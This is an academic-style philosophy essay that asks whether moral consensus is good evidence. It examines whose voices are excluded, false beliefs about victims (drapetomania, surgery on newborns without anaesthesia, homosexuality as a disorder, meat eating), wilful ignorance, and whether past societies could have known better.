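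The analogy between science and morality is weakest when we try to confirm the results. Vickers, in *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, gives the example of continental drift, which scientists agreed on before they had built instruments to observe the movement with. Moral verdicts have no check as independent as this, as McGrath pointed out in her comparison with weather forecasters.

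The 95% threshold also works differently in morality than in science. Suppose a verdict harms a minority that makes up 4% of the population. If everyone in the minority rejects the verdict and everyone else accepts it, it passes with 96% agreement. A dissenting 4% in science would usually just be people with another theory, but these dissenters may be the only people who know what it is like to live under the verdict. A version of the test for morality would have to take into account who disagrees as well as how many.

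If Kitcher, Habermas and Anderson are right about morality, it differs from geology in a deeper way. Whether continents move does not depend on whether anyone accepts it. But Anderson believes that moral rules are principles that people could all accept. If so, the affected people's refusal to accept a rule is part of what makes it defective, and not only evidence of a separate defect. A moral realist can reject this view and still treat the affected people as important witnesses.

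### Can one history support the view?

Critics object that Anderson draws a general lesson from one country. Abolition happened differently elsewhere, and powerful people have sometimes improved the treatment of groups that never organised resistance. Critics also say she undervalues argument, because people can protest for bad causes as easily as for good ones, whereas careful reasoning should tend to favour the truth.

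An example from Anderson's own work supports the critics. Her lecture on free labour opens with William Brisbane, a South Carolina slaveholder who was shaken by reading an argument against slavery by the Baptist minister Francis Wayland. Nobody had forced Brisbane to listen, but he later moved north and freed slaves he had owned.

But her evidence is wider than the critics acknowledge, since it includes Haiti and Jamaica. Other philosophers have also drawn similar lessons from other movements. In *Making Space for Justice*, Moody-Adams describes progressive social movements from abolition to #MeToo and Black Lives Matter as sources of moral inquiry as well as political change. The remaining problem is selection, because these are mostly movements whose aims these philosophers already share. A fair test would also count movements that led societies towards worse verdicts.

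Anderson's strongest claim is that powerful people will not really listen to those below them until they lose the power to enforce their own wishes routinely. Brisbane is a counterexample if the claim allows no exceptions. The marker does not depend on this claim. Even if argument alone sometimes corrects a consensus, agreement among people who never heard from those it harms is still poor evidence that the consensus is right.

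### Animals, infants and future people

Some affected parties, such as infants, pigs and people not yet born, cannot argue for themselves. If the marker flags every verdict reached without hearing from the affected parties, it will flag every verdict about these groups, including the verdict that torturing infants is wrong. An examiner then cannot use it to tell good verdicts about them from bad ones.

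Other people can speak for those who are not heard, and this has sometimes worked. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822 after campaigners argued for it. In *Situated Knowledge and Situated Values* (2023), Haslanger says that animal rights movements have changed how we think about food. These examples are evidence against any claim that only victims' own resistance can improve their treatment.

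Proxies can make serious mistakes, though, as many did in the history of slavery. Slaveholders claimed to speak for their slaves when they called them happy. Condorcet spoke for slaves with much better intentions but still recommended decades more slavery. In both cases, slaves could show by their actions that their supposed representatives were wrong. A pig's representative is much less likely to be corrected, and two people who both claim to speak for the pig may have no agreed way to settle who is right. People also disagree about which beings need a representative.

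Behaviour can provide some check on what a proxy says. Anderson's evidence from escapes did not depend on anything the slaves said, and researchers can use a similar method with animals, for instance by measuring how heavy a door a hen will push open to reach a nest. Infants cry, and people can sometimes describe later how they were treated as children, though some defend the beatings they received. This evidence makes a proxy more reliable about what hurts, but it is less useful for deciding how much the hurt should count against other people's interests.

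Future people cannot speak for themselves. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, whose job is to press public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. A commissioner can supply some of the missing information through forecasts and challenge officials by making them answer difficult questions. But people living in 2300 cannot correct her if she misjudges what they will care about.

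## False beliefs about the victims

People who never hear from those they harm can easily believe false things about them. For example, many doctors once thought newborn babies could not feel pain. If mistakes like this led to many of the verdicts later generations rejected, an examiner can look for them, because it is easier to check whether a baby feels pain than whether an act is wrong.

### Shared principles and disputed facts

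The philosophers Richard Boyd and David Brink developed this idea in the 1980s to defend moral realism. J. L. Mackie had argued that the depth of moral disagreement between societies is a reason to doubt that there are any moral facts. Boyd and Brink replied that many of these disagreements are really about something else. Consider this argument:

1. It is wrong to cause someone serious pain without a good reason.
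2. Newborn babies do not feel pain.
3. So surgeons do not wrong newborn babies in this way by operating without pain relief.

Two people may accept the same moral principle and still disagree about how to treat babies because one of them knows more about babies. In *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), Boyd claims that agreement on non-moral questions would remove almost all disagreement about everyday moral issues. Brink, in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), stresses that the non-moral questions may be hard ones about economics, human nature or religion. A moral dispute could therefore last for centuries even if it rested entirely on a factual disagreement.

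The American dispute over slavery only partly fits this account. Planters shared many of the abolitionists' principles but said that Africans were different. If they meant that Africans suffered less or could not look after themselves, their claim was factual and false. They may instead have meant that God had given Africans a lower rank, which no experiment could have refuted.

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell use false beliefs to explain why societies exclude whole groups from moral concern. They argue that people can extend concern far beyond their own group when they feel safe, but tend to withdraw it when they think outsiders carry disease, plan violence or take more than they contribute. Leaders who want to exclude a group can therefore spread false claims of this kind, as the Nazis did when they compared Jews to vermin. Such claims need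 not belittle the victims' minds. In Evan Williams's example, the antisemite who believed in a Jewish conspiracy presumably thought Jews were very capable.

Excluding a group can also create evidence that seems to justify the exclusion. Mill observed in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) that what people called the nature of women was largely a result of how society had treated them. A man who helped to keep girls out of universities could truthfully say that he knew few learned women. His mistake was to attribute this to women's nature, and a claim about the cause is harder to check than the observation itself.

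### A disease that made slaves run away

In May 1851, the Louisiana physician Samuel Cartwright published a paper in a respectable New Orleans medical journal. According to the Jim Crow Museum's *Drapetomania* (2005), he claimed to have discovered two diseases that affected only Black people, and believed that these diseases made slavery medically necessary for the slaves. He said that one of them, drapetomania, caused slaves to run away.

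In *Diseases and Peculiarities of the Negro Race*, Cartwright admitted that medical authorities did not know of drapetomania, but said that planters and overseers knew its symptom well. He considered it a disease of the mind and more curable than most. His treatment, quoted in FindZebra's *Drapetomania*, began with good food, warm houses and a ban on going out at night. If slaves still tried to hold their heads as high as their master's, he advised punishing them until they became submissive again.

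Cartwright's diagnosis let planters explain away the escapes that Anderson cites as evidence of discontent. Its main symptom was running away, which was also what it was supposed to explain, so no number of escapes could count against it. Comparing enslaved people with other workers was more useful. Frederick Law Olmsted, who travelled through the South as a journalist in the 1850s, pointed out that white indentured servants had often run away too, and joked that the disease must have come from Europe.

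The criticism of Cartwright's diagnosis played little part in ending slavery, which the United States abolished in 1865 after a civil war. The diagnosis also cannot have created the belief that slavery was acceptable, because Virginians had kept slaves for about two hundred years before Cartwright offered his explanation of why slaves ran away.

### Surgery on newborn babies

Doctors had more respectable reasons for doubting that newborn babies feel pain. Anand and Hickey explained in a 1987 review that early neurological studies had concluded that babies respond to painful stimuli without using the cortex, the outer part of the brain. Other doctors reasoned that babies cannot interpret pain as adults do because they do not remember it, or that a high pain threshold would protect them during birth.

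*Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* (Yuki, Matsunami and colleagues, 2017) cites a report from the 1980s about newborns who had surgery to close a blood vessel near the heart. Of these babies, 77% received a muscle relaxant alone or with nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic gas. A muscle relaxant does not relieve pain, but it prevents the movement and crying that might have alerted the surgeon to it.

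Kanwaljeet Anand and his colleagues tested this practice in *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (1987). Sixteen premature babies having the same operation received nitrous oxide and a muscle relaxant, and eight of them, chosen at random, also received fentanyl, a strong opioid painkiller. The babies without fentanyl had much larger rises in adrenaline and other stress hormones, broke down more protein over the next few days, and had more circulatory and metabolic complications. In a second trial, on 36 newborns, the researchers added the anaesthetic halothane for some. Yuki and colleagues report that the babies without halothane had higher stress hormones and more complications, including stomach bleeding and irregular heartbeats.

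Stress hormones do not prove that a baby felt pain, since an unconscious body can also react to injury. But the complications gave doctors a reason to change their practice whatever they thought about babies' minds. *Neonatal pain* (1993) reports a survey of 352 American specialists in newborn care. Nearly all thought that even the most premature babies could feel pain, and most said they always advocated anaesthesia during surgery. Use of painkillers after surgery varied more.

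This looks like the kind of case Boyd and Brink describe, since nobody had to be persuaded that hurting babies is bad, but many of the doctors who gave little pain relief did not hold the false belief that newborns feel no pain. *Paediatric anaesthetists' perceptions of neonatal and infant pain* (1988) reports a survey of all 66 members of a professional association in Britain and Ireland, of whom 60 replied. Most believed that newborns feel pain but were still reluctant to prescribe painkillers. Anand, Sippell and colleagues (1988), in *Does halothane anaesthesia decrease the metabolic and endocrine stress responses*, attribute the widespread use of light anaesthesia to worries about the drugs' side effects. An examiner who looked only for false beliefs about the babies might have missed the more important mistake, which was about the balance of risks.

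The trials were only part of what changed practice. Andersen (2020), in *To know where we came from*, gives part of the credit to Jill Lawson, whose premature son Jeffrey had heart surgery without anaesthesia and later died. She publicised his case, speaking on behalf of a patient too young to speak.

### Homosexuality as a mental disorder

In the 1950s, most American psychiatrists regarded homosexuality as a symptom of severe emotional disorder. The psychologist Evelyn Hooker (1957), in *The Adjustment of the Male Overt Homosexual*, pointed out that few clinicians had ever studied gay men outside clinics, prisons and military detention. Most of their evidence therefore came from men who were more likely to be troubled than gay men in general.

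Hooker recruited thirty gay men, largely through the Mattachine Society, an early gay organisation, and matched each with a heterosexual man of similar age, education and IQ. She excluded men from either group who were in therapy or seemed considerably disturbed. All sixty men took the Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in inkblots. Clinicians at the time diagnosed homosexuality with this test. Two experts, who did not know which men were gay, studied the records and rated each man's adjustment from 1 (superior) to 5 (maladjusted).

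One expert gave a rating of 3 or better to 22 of the gay men and 23 of the heterosexual men. A second gave that rating to 22 of the gay men and 19 of the heterosexual men. A third, who rated the men from stories they told about pictures, also found no significant difference between the groups.

Hooker then gave the two Rorschach experts the records in matched pairs and asked them to pick out the gay man in each. They got 17 and 18 right out of 30, when guessing would give 15 on average. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 18 right about 18% of the time. The experts complained that there were no clues, and both said the records they thought were gay men's didn't look like the disturbed ones they saw in clinics. One man whom they rated 1 and 2 had been a college teacher until the police caught him in suspicious circumstances with another man, which ended his career within minutes.

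Hooker knew that her samples were not random, and the two experts often disagreed about individual men. She also acknowledged that the tests might miss a disturbance that appeared only in sexual situations. But she was asking whether homosexuality is necessarily a symptom of pathology. To refute the claim that it is, she wrote, "All we need is a single case in which the answer is negative." Her study was well suited to this question, though it could not show how common mental illness was among gay men.

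Some psychoanalysts whose own research conflicted with Hooker's results concluded that her tests must be inadequate. Others could say that homosexuality was itself a disorder, however well a man functioned otherwise. No inkblot test could settle that disagreement, because it was partly about what to count as a disorder.

The American Psychiatric Association had to decide this question when it reconsidered its diagnostic manual. Gay activists, who had been disrupting the association's meetings since 1970, had pressed psychiatrists to reconsider. Robert Spitzer, who drafted the proposal for change, argued that a mental disorder must regularly cause distress or impair how a person functions. Once psychiatrists accepted that definition, evidence like Hooker's mattered a great deal. The association's trustees voted in December 1973 to remove homosexuality from the manual's list of disorders, and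 about 58% of the members who voted in a referendum the next year supported them. Florida Tech's *Gay & Straight* says that the American Psychological Association also backed the change, stating that homosexuality implies no impairment in judgment or reliability.

The public's moral view hardly changed. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, about seven in ten people said in 1973 that sex between adults of the same sex was always wrong, and slightly more said so in 1990. Many of the people who held this view had presumably never based it on psychiatry, and those who had could rely on religion or disgust instead.

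### Beliefs that follow from what people want to do

Cartwright's disease looks like an excuse, while the beliefs about newborns look more like honest mistakes, though they also spared doctors an uncomfortable thought. We can rarely tell from history whether the belief or the practice it justified came first. Psychologists have tried to find out by studying people who like animals and eat them.

In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status* (2010), Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian had people eat either dried beef or dried nuts and then answer questions about animals. Those who had eaten beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general and gave a cow a lower moral status. Eating beef also lowered their estimate of the cow's capacity to suffer, but only indirectly.

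In the first study of *Don't Mind Meat?*, Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012) asked Australian students to rate the extent to which 32 animals had mental capacities such as pain, fear and memory, and to say whether they would eat them. The more willing students were to eat an animal, the less mind they thought it had (r = −0.42). This correlation does not show whether the willingness or the belief came first, since people might avoid eating animals they already consider intelligent.

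The next experiment comes closer to answering this. Sixty-six meat-eating students saw a picture of a cow or a sheep and read that it would spend its time grazing. They later saw the other animal and read that it would be slaughtered for meat. They rated the second animal's mental capacities lower, at 4.08 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.30 for the grazing animal. In a third experiment, which *Who Denies Animal Mind in Response to the Meat Paradox?* (2024) summarises, participants whom the researchers had asked to eat gourmet beef attributed less mind to such animals than participants who expected an apple. Bastian and colleagues also found that participants who attributed less mind to the animals felt less bad about eating the meat.

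*Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the first two studies with 959 meat eaters. The correlation was almost the same (r = −0.45), and the effect of mentioning slaughter was a little smaller (0.30 standard deviations instead of 0.40). In both versions, participants always rated the grazing animal first, so the order of the questions could explain some of this effect.

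The results make it likely that people adjust their factual beliefs to suit what they are about to do. But the fall was small, about a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale, and the participants still thought that cows and sheep had minds. An adjustment this small might make people more comfortable eating meat, but it seems unlikely to be the main reason they think eating meat is acceptable.

### Recognising people as human and harming them anyway

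The philosopher Kate Manne doubts that cruelty usually depends on failing to see the victims as human. In *Down Girl* (2017), she argues that recognising someone as human also means recognising them as a possible rival, traitor or usurper. We do not resent objects or take revenge on them. One of her main examples is a man who murdered six people near Santa Barbara in 2014 and complained that women gave other men the love he believed they owed him. He attributed preferences, feelings and choices to women, and hated them for those choices.

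The psychologist Harriet Over makes a related case in *Seven Challenges for the Dehumanization Hypothesis* (2021). Propagandists compare their victims to rats, but they also call them criminals and traitors, terms that apply only to people. People also use animal names for those they love or admire, such as "little monkey" for a daughter. Over argues that many experiments which seemed to show people denying human qualities to outsiders had asked mostly about pleasant qualities. When she and her colleagues also asked about unpleasant ones, participants readily attributed those to the outsiders, so they apparently still thought of them as people, though worse ones.

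David Livingstone Smith, a philosopher who argues that perpetrators do dehumanise their victims, replies that they can see victims as human and subhuman at once, and find them monstrous for that reason. This may be true of some atrocities, but it makes it hard to check whether a perpetrator believed his victims were subhuman, because plainly treating them as people no longer counts as evidence that he didn't.

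Manne and Over are most persuasive against the claim that people would stop harming others if they realised their victims could think and feel. Their arguments are weaker against Buchanan and Powell's account, in which the false beliefs may be about what the victims are planning. A man who knows that his neighbours are human may still attack them because he believes a false rumour that they have poisoned the well.

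### Roman slavery

Roman slavery is a hard case for both versions. Free Romans could hardly believe that slaves were a different kind of being, because they knew they might become slaves themselves. Armies enslaved their prisoners, pirates kidnapped travellers, and Roman law had rules for restoring the rights of citizens who came home from captivity. Many citizens had been slaves, and some went on to own large numbers of slaves. Pliny the Elder reports that one freedman, Isidorus, left 4,116 slaves when he died.

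Roman lawyers also did not claim that some people are slaves by nature. The jurist Florentinus defined slavery as a legal institution that makes one person the property of another, "contrary to nature". The philosopher Seneca reminded masters that their slaves were born, breathed and died as they did. He concluded that masters should treat their slaves kindly, but he did not call for abolition.

A defender of the factual account can say that the Romans were wrong about something other than the slaves themselves. In *Shame and Necessity* (1993), Bernard Williams argues that most ancient Greeks considered slavery necessary rather than just, and saw enslavement as terrible luck. If the Romans thought the same, they may have been mistaken about whether a city could manage without slaves. This is plausible, but it is a mistake about economics and politics. Better information about the slaves would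 not have corrected it, and a former slave who bought slaves of his own already had that information.

The contrast between Rome and America suggests why only some societies develop false beliefs about their victims. The historian Barbara Fields argued in 1990 that Americans needed a racial ideology to explain slavery in a republic founded on natural rights. If all men are created equal, a slaveholder has to believe that some defect in his slaves justifies denying them that equality. Few Romans had accepted such a principle, so they had less need for false beliefs to justify slavery.

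### What correcting the belief would change

If people reached a verdict because of a false belief, correcting that belief should change the minds of those who share the underlying principle. The marker is then a reason both to doubt the verdict and to expect its reversal, although the reversal may be slow if the facts are hard to establish. Of the three cases, surgery on newborns fits this pattern most closely, and practice there changed within about a decade.

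If people adopted a false belief about the victims to defend a verdict they already held, correcting the belief may change nothing, because they can find another defence. A planter who stopped believing in drapetomania, a supposed mental illness that made enslaved people run away, could still defend slavery by citing the Bible or the profits from cotton. But people rarely invent excuses for things that seem plainly acceptable to them, so the false belief suggests that the verdict conflicts with some principle its defenders hold. That is a reason to think the verdict mistaken by their own standards, though it is much weaker evidence about whether they will ever abandon it.

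The marker can also flag sound verdicts. In 1876, the Italian doctor Cesare Lombroso claimed that many criminals were throwbacks to an earlier stage of evolution and that he could recognise them by their skulls and faces. Charles Goring compared about 3,000 English convicts with other men and reported in 1913 that there was no such physical type. People had believed something false about thieves, but they still thought theft was wrong, because the case against theft did not depend on criminals' anatomy.

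An examiner therefore needs to know not only whether somebody holds the false belief, but how much their verdict depends on it. For past societies, we can check whether the belief or the verdict came first, and whether people who lost the belief also changed their verdict. We can ask living people directly. If a woman says it is fine to eat pigs because they feel very little, we can ask whether she would stop if pigs turned out to feel as much as dogs. If she says she would carry on, better evidence about pigs is unlikely to change her verdict. If she says she would stop, but does not want to see the evidence, her ignorance is partly her own choice.

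## Ignorance that people choose or protect

The woman who does not want to see the evidence about pigs is in a state that medieval theologians called affected ignorance. In the *Summa Theologiae*, Thomas Aquinas asked when ignorance makes an act involuntary. A man who takes proper care before shooting an arrow and still kills a passer-by does not kill him voluntarily. But ignorance can also be voluntary. A person may neglect to learn something he could and should know, or he may want not to know, so that he has an excuse for a sin or nothing to hold him back from it. The second kind is affected ignorance, and Aquinas thought it usually makes a sin worse, because the sinner accepts ignorance in order to be free to sin.

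The American philosopher Michele Moody-Adams applied the idea of affected ignorance to whole societies in *Culture, Responsibility, and Affected Ignorance* (1994). Wieland (2016) reports in *Willful Ignorance* that she defines it as "choosing not to know what one can and should know", and says that it sometimes means refusing to consider whether a practice one takes part in might be wrong. Her usage is broader than Aquinas's because it includes some of what he treated as neglect. In a 1999 paper, she called widespread affected ignorance the main obstacle to moral progress in social practices.

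She gives examples of four forms it can take:

- A torturer uses harmless names for his methods, such as "the parrot's swing", and so avoids thinking about the pain they cause.
- The head of an investment bank insists on not being told how the bank makes its profits.
- A mother does not ask how her son can afford to give her expensive presents.
- A university administrator refuses to investigate a complaint of harassment against a colleague.

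### When ignorance is wilful

Wieland turns these examples into a definition. He holds that a person's ignorance of some fact is wilful if:

1. the fact implies that something she or somebody else does is wrong;
2. she should have considered it;
3. she could have considered it without unreasonable difficulty;
4. she does not consider it; and
5. she does not because it would be inconvenient.

He allows that there are other cases, such as not wanting to know the weather in Amsterdam, but these do not hold back moral progress.

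The truth can be inconvenient for different reasons. The banker wants to keep making money. The administrator failed to prevent the harassment, and the facts would damage her reputation or self-image. The mother loves her son and does not want to learn that he deals drugs. An examiner who looked only for judges who profit from a verdict might therefore miss people like the mother.

Wieland also thinks that wilful ignorance comes in degrees. A slaveholder sees his slaves suffer every day and has to make an effort not to notice, while someone who buys a cheap T-shirt never meets the people who sewed it and would have to make an effort to find out about them. He compares the two cases to not answering the phone and not making a call.

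Philosophers disagree about whether wilfully ignorant people must suspect the truth. Kevin Lynch thinks they must, because otherwise they have not chosen anything. Wieland replies that shoppers who care about working conditions are often suspicious of cheap clothes, while those who do not care rarely think about how the clothes were made. If Lynch were right, only the shoppers who care could be wilfully ignorant, which seems backwards. Wieland requires only that people fail to look because the truth would be inconvenient. This sounds right, but it makes wilful ignorance harder to prove, because a historian may find a suspicion recorded in a diary but is unlikely to find a motive that the writer was unaware of.

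The definition's first condition also assumes that the conduct is wrong, so an examiner can't use it to find out whether a disputed practice is wrong. Moody-Adams's original examples don't have this problem, because the people in them avoid finding out whether something is true, whatever the answer turns out to be. An examiner can likewise ask whether the people who shared a consensus avoided information that would have mattered by their own standards.

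### Appiah's three signs

In 2010 the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah proposed three signs that future generations will condemn a practice, in an article for the *Washington Post*. Green (2010), in *What will future generations condemn us for?*, a blog post that shares the article's title, quotes the passage. The signs are:

1. People have already heard the arguments against the practice.
2. Its defenders tend not to offer moral counterarguments, and appeal instead to tradition, human nature or necessity.
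3. Its supporters avoid truths that might force them to face the evils they are complicit in.

Appiah calls the last of these strategic ignorance, which is much the same as Moody-Adams's affected ignorance. His example is people who did not think about how slaves produced the sugar they ate or the cotton they wore. Abolitionists responded by publishing detailed drawings of slave ships.

A position may be weak if the arguments against it are well known and its defenders, who have had time to answer them, still have no good answer. Appiah gives duelling as an example in *Honor and Moral Revolutions* (2010), a radio interview on The Kojo Nnamdi Show. When the Duke of Wellington fought a duel as prime minister, duelling was illegal and the church condemned it. Everyone also knew that a duel shows who is the better or luckier shot, not who is right. Appiah thinks Americans sensed that slavery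 was wrong long before they gave it up. He says Thomas Jefferson's sentences suddenly become enormously long and rambling when Jefferson looks for something to say in its defence.

But people have heard arguments against almost everything, including taxes and vaccination. We can also infer very little from the sign about when a practice will end. About 2,200 years before the United States abolished slavery, Aristotle reported in the *Politics* that some people thought it was contrary to nature and therefore unjust.

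Appeals to tradition or necessity may be a sign of weakness, because people with a good moral argument would normally use it. In 1773 Patrick Henry, a Virginia politician who owned slaves, wrote that he kept them because of the general inconvenience of living without them. "I will not, I cannot justify it," he added. But southern politicians later stopped apologising. In 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun called slavery "a positive good", and by then defenders were offering many moral arguments, including the claim that slaves were better off than northern workers. The sign was easier to see in 1773 than in the decades just before abolition, because defenders who come under attack have a reason to invent better arguments.

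Necessity can also be a good moral defence. Few people would condemn a doctor who leaves one patient to die because she has only one ventilator. The defence depends on whether the practice really is necessary, and we can often check this.

Avoiding the facts about a practice may indicate that the moral consensus behind it is weak, because somebody who expected to find nothing wrong would have less reason to avoid looking. But people also look away for innocent reasons. Most people would rather not watch heart surgery, but they do not doubt that surgeons should perform it. To tell disgust from a guilty conscience, we could ask whether people also avoid a plain written account of the facts.

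In a passage quoted in Patheos' *Today's moral blind spots*, Appiah warns that it can be hard at the time to tell a movement like abolition from one like Prohibition, the campaign against alcohol, which later generations considered misguided. He expected people to condemn four practices: the American prison system, industrial meat production, the treatment of the elderly in institutions, and damage to the environment. Afflictor quotes him on prisons, where he finds all three signs: people already know that imprisonment on this scale wastes lives, those who defend prison conditions usually talk about costs or administration, and most people avoid hearing the details.

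The Patheos blogger thought the signs best fitted abortion, which Appiah had not mentioned. Defenders of abortion rights do offer moral arguments, such as a woman's right to decide what happens to her body, so the second sign does not clearly apply. The example shows how easily people can find the signs in a practice they already oppose. First Things' *Moral Blind Spots* argues that Appiah overlooks a common feature of past atrocities, the denial that some group of people had human value. That omission would explain why he needs a separate warning about Prohibition, but an examiner who looked for this denial would first have to decide which beings have human value.

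### How people defend eating meat

Jared Piazza and his colleagues tested something close to Appiah's second sign in *Rationalizing Meat Consumption* (2015). They asked two groups why it is all right to eat meat, and between 83% and 91% of the justifications were that it is natural, normal, necessary or nice, meaning that it tastes good. The first three correspond roughly to human nature, tradition and necessity. This supports Appiah's remark, quoted in Kavvanah's *What will future generations condemn us for?* (2010), that people who eat factory-farmed bacon or chicken rarely offer a moral justification for it.

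In further studies, people who agreed more strongly with these defences tended to have moral concern for fewer animals and to think animals had less capacity to think and feel. This fits the experiments on beef and nuts. Meat eaters who agreed more strongly also tended to feel less guilty. The defences may relieve guilt, as the researchers suggest, but people who never felt guilty might also find them more convincing.

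It is hard to say how unusual these answers are, because the studies did not ask about practices that almost nobody questions. If asked why it is all right to raise their own children, many parents would probably say that it is natural, normal and enjoyable. People seldom prepare moral arguments for things they have never had to defend. The answers are more informative about eating meat, because critics have long challenged it, but some of them could still form part of a sound argument. If people needed meat to stay healthy, that would be a serious moral reason to eat it. The claim that they need it is doubtful for most adults in rich countries, since dietitians generally consider well-planned vegetarian diets adequate, but nutritional evidence can settle it.

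### Experiments on avoided information

*Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang, describes an experiment on whether people avoid learning that they are harming someone. Each participant chose between two ways of paying herself and a stranger. Option A gave her $6 and the stranger $1, while option B gave them $5 each. When participants could see all the amounts, 74% chose the equal split.

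Other participants could see only their own payments, still $6 for A and $5 for B. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, with A giving the stranger $5 and B only $1. If they were swapped, A was better for both of them. Participants could click a button to find out for free which version they were playing, but 44% did not. Among those whose hidden payments matched the original game, only 38% chose the equal split. Many people who would apparently have been fair if they had seen the consequences were selfish when they could avoid seeing them.

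Linh Vu and her colleagues combined the results of many such experiments in *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), which covers 6,531 participants and 33,603 decisions. On average, 40% of participants avoided information they could easily have obtained. Participants who had the option to stay ignorant made generous choices 15.6 percentage points less often than those who received the information automatically. Those who chose to find out made generous choices 7 percentage points more often than those who received the information automatically. This suggests that some of the people who choose to find out already want to be generous, so giving everyone the facts would not make them all behave like the people who chose to find out.

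People's reasons for avoiding the information are less clear than their behaviour. Vu and colleagues think the results fit people wanting an excuse that protects their self-image. Wieland mentions another possibility, proposed by Kai Spiekermann and Arne Weiss, that some participants sincerely think they are allowed to act on the information they already have. The experiments also tested what people do, not what they believe is right, so participants could avoid the button without concluding that selfishness is fair.

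Zachary Grossman showed in 2014 that much of the ignorance depends on what happens if people do nothing. In his version, 45% of participants stayed ignorant when they had to click to see the stranger's payments. The share fell to 25% when they had to click either way, and to 3% when they would see the payments unless they clicked to hide them. Many people seem willing to remain ignorant of an awkward fact if they don't have to do anything, but few will act to avoid seeing it.

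It therefore matters who decides what a society sees by default. From 1836 to 1844, the United States House of Representatives set aside petitions against slavery without discussing them. In the same period, Southern postmasters refused to deliver abolitionist newspapers. In recent decades, several American states have passed laws against secret filming on farms, although federal courts have struck down some of them. Under rules like these, an ordinary citizen can remain ignorant without choosing to.

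Such rules are also easier to identify than private motives, because a historian can read the statute and the debates about it without guessing what anybody suspected. But secrecy can have a good purpose, as when a judge closes an adoption hearing to protect a child. An examiner should therefore ask whether the rule protects the people whom the practice might harm or the people who run it.

### Could the ancients have known better?

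In her 1994 paper, Moody-Adams rejected the view that a culture can make its members unable to know that something is wrong. She argued that anyone who can negate a sentence can question their society's practices. An ancient Greek who understood the claim that slavery is just could also understand the claim that it is not, and could ask which was true. Wieland quotes Neil Levy's reply that being able to imagine a world without slaves does not give anyone a reason to take the idea seriously.

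Benson's main counterexample among the masters in *Culture and Responsibility* is Aristotle, a privileged free man who had good reasons not to examine slavery but examined it anyway. He considered objections, rejected some of the usual Greek justifications, and concluded that slavery was right for people who were slaves by nature. Benson thinks Aristotle's social position may have kept him from seeing the evidence that would have corrected him. An aristocrat did not work beside slaves and probably knew few of them well, and slavery gave them little opportunity to show him what they could do.

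Benson's other example is a Greek slave who thought slavery was more or less justified. His masters had brought him up to think of himself as another person's equipment. To question slavery, he would first have had to see it as something people had made and could change, when almost everyone around him considered it a fact of life. Benson thinks it would be unfair to expect this of him, even if he was capable of it in principle.

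Moody-Adams could reply that blaming culture gives us too flattering a picture of our ancestors. Benson agrees that this is a danger, but points out that Moody-Adams's view can make people smug about how much they can know from their own position.

In *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, Rosen (1999) makes a more general argument. He imagines a lord in ancient Sumer who buys and sells people and separates families to suit himself. Rosen says nobody in the ancient Near East had ever objected to slavery on principle. The lord may have been as reflective and conscientious as anyone could reasonably expect, and only a moral genius would have seen that he was doing wrong. Rosen thinks we should condemn what the lord did but not blame him for it. He contrasts the lord with Jefferson, who knew the case against slavery.

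Rosen compares moral ignorance with ignorance of mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem could in principle always have been proved, but nobody blames the great mathematicians who failed to prove it. People can also be blameless for missing something that is easy to discover. If somebody has secretly put a map of property boundaries in a walker's backpack, the walker could avoid trespassing by looking inside, but he has no reason to look. This is a good answer to Moody-Adams's claim that people could easily have known better, at least where nobody had raised a doubt.

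Rosen's argument is less convincing once people have begun to voice doubts. He also excuses an ordinary American father in 1952 who saved money to send his sons to college but not his daughters, because everyone he took seriously thought the same way. But American women had won the vote in 1920 and had attended universities for generations, so the father had far more reason than the Sumerian to question that view. Elinor Mason and Alan Wilson argue in *Vice, Blameworthiness and Cultural Ignorance* (2017) that even widespread ignorance can be blameworthy if it comes from vices such as arrogance or intellectual laziness.

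Nigel Pleasants finds it implausible that so many people stayed wilfully ignorant about slavery for so long, and thinks they could not have known better while there was no practical alternative. Wieland answers that few slaveholders were forced to keep slaves. He adds that a practice's long history may strengthen the motive for ignorance, since people who have done something for years have more to be ashamed of if it is wrong.

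In *On Being "Blameless Among One's Contemporaries"*, Arpaly agrees with Rosen that people can be honestly ignorant about morality, by which she means mistaken without negligence, self-deception or wishful thinking. Her best example is the belief that masturbation is wrong, which was once nearly universal in many places and led people to treat children cruelly. Immanuel Kant thought it was worse than suicide. It is hard to see what most people gained from believing this. They had learned it from others and had never met anyone who doubted it, which is also how most of us got our beliefs about medicine.

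Arpaly nevertheless denies that honest moral ignorance excuses anyone. Ignorance of ordinary facts cancels credit as well as blame. Someone who hands over vitamins believing that they are poison, for example, deserves no praise for the good that results. If moral ignorance worked in the same way, Huckleberry Finn would deserve no credit for helping a slave escape in Mark Twain's novel, because he believes that this is wrong. Arpaly thinks he does deserve credit if he helps because he recognises the man's humanity, so she concludes that moral ignorance does not cancel blame.

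### Blaming a person and trusting a verdict

An examiner does not need to settle this dispute about blame, because settling it would not show whether a person's moral verdict was correct. Even for ignorance that is the person's own fault, Smith (1983) lists three positions: the ignorance may fully excuse what she then does, partly excuse it, or not excuse it at all.

People can be blameless for their ignorance even when it makes their judgment poor evidence. If burglars blindfold a night watchman, he is not to blame for failing to see them, but his report that he saw nobody is no evidence that the building was empty. Aristotle's conclusion about slaves is hardly better evidence if, as Benson thinks, slavery hid their abilities from him. And if only a moral genius could have seen that slavery was wrong in Sumer, a thousand lords agreeing that it was acceptable shows only that there was no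 moral genius among them.

The same facts that excuse people's ignorance can make their agreement worthless as evidence. But blameworthy ignorance may not weaken a verdict if other people have examined the evidence. A man might oppose beating children and refuse to read any research on it because he hates to be contradicted. He is at fault, but the case against beating children does not depend on what he has read.

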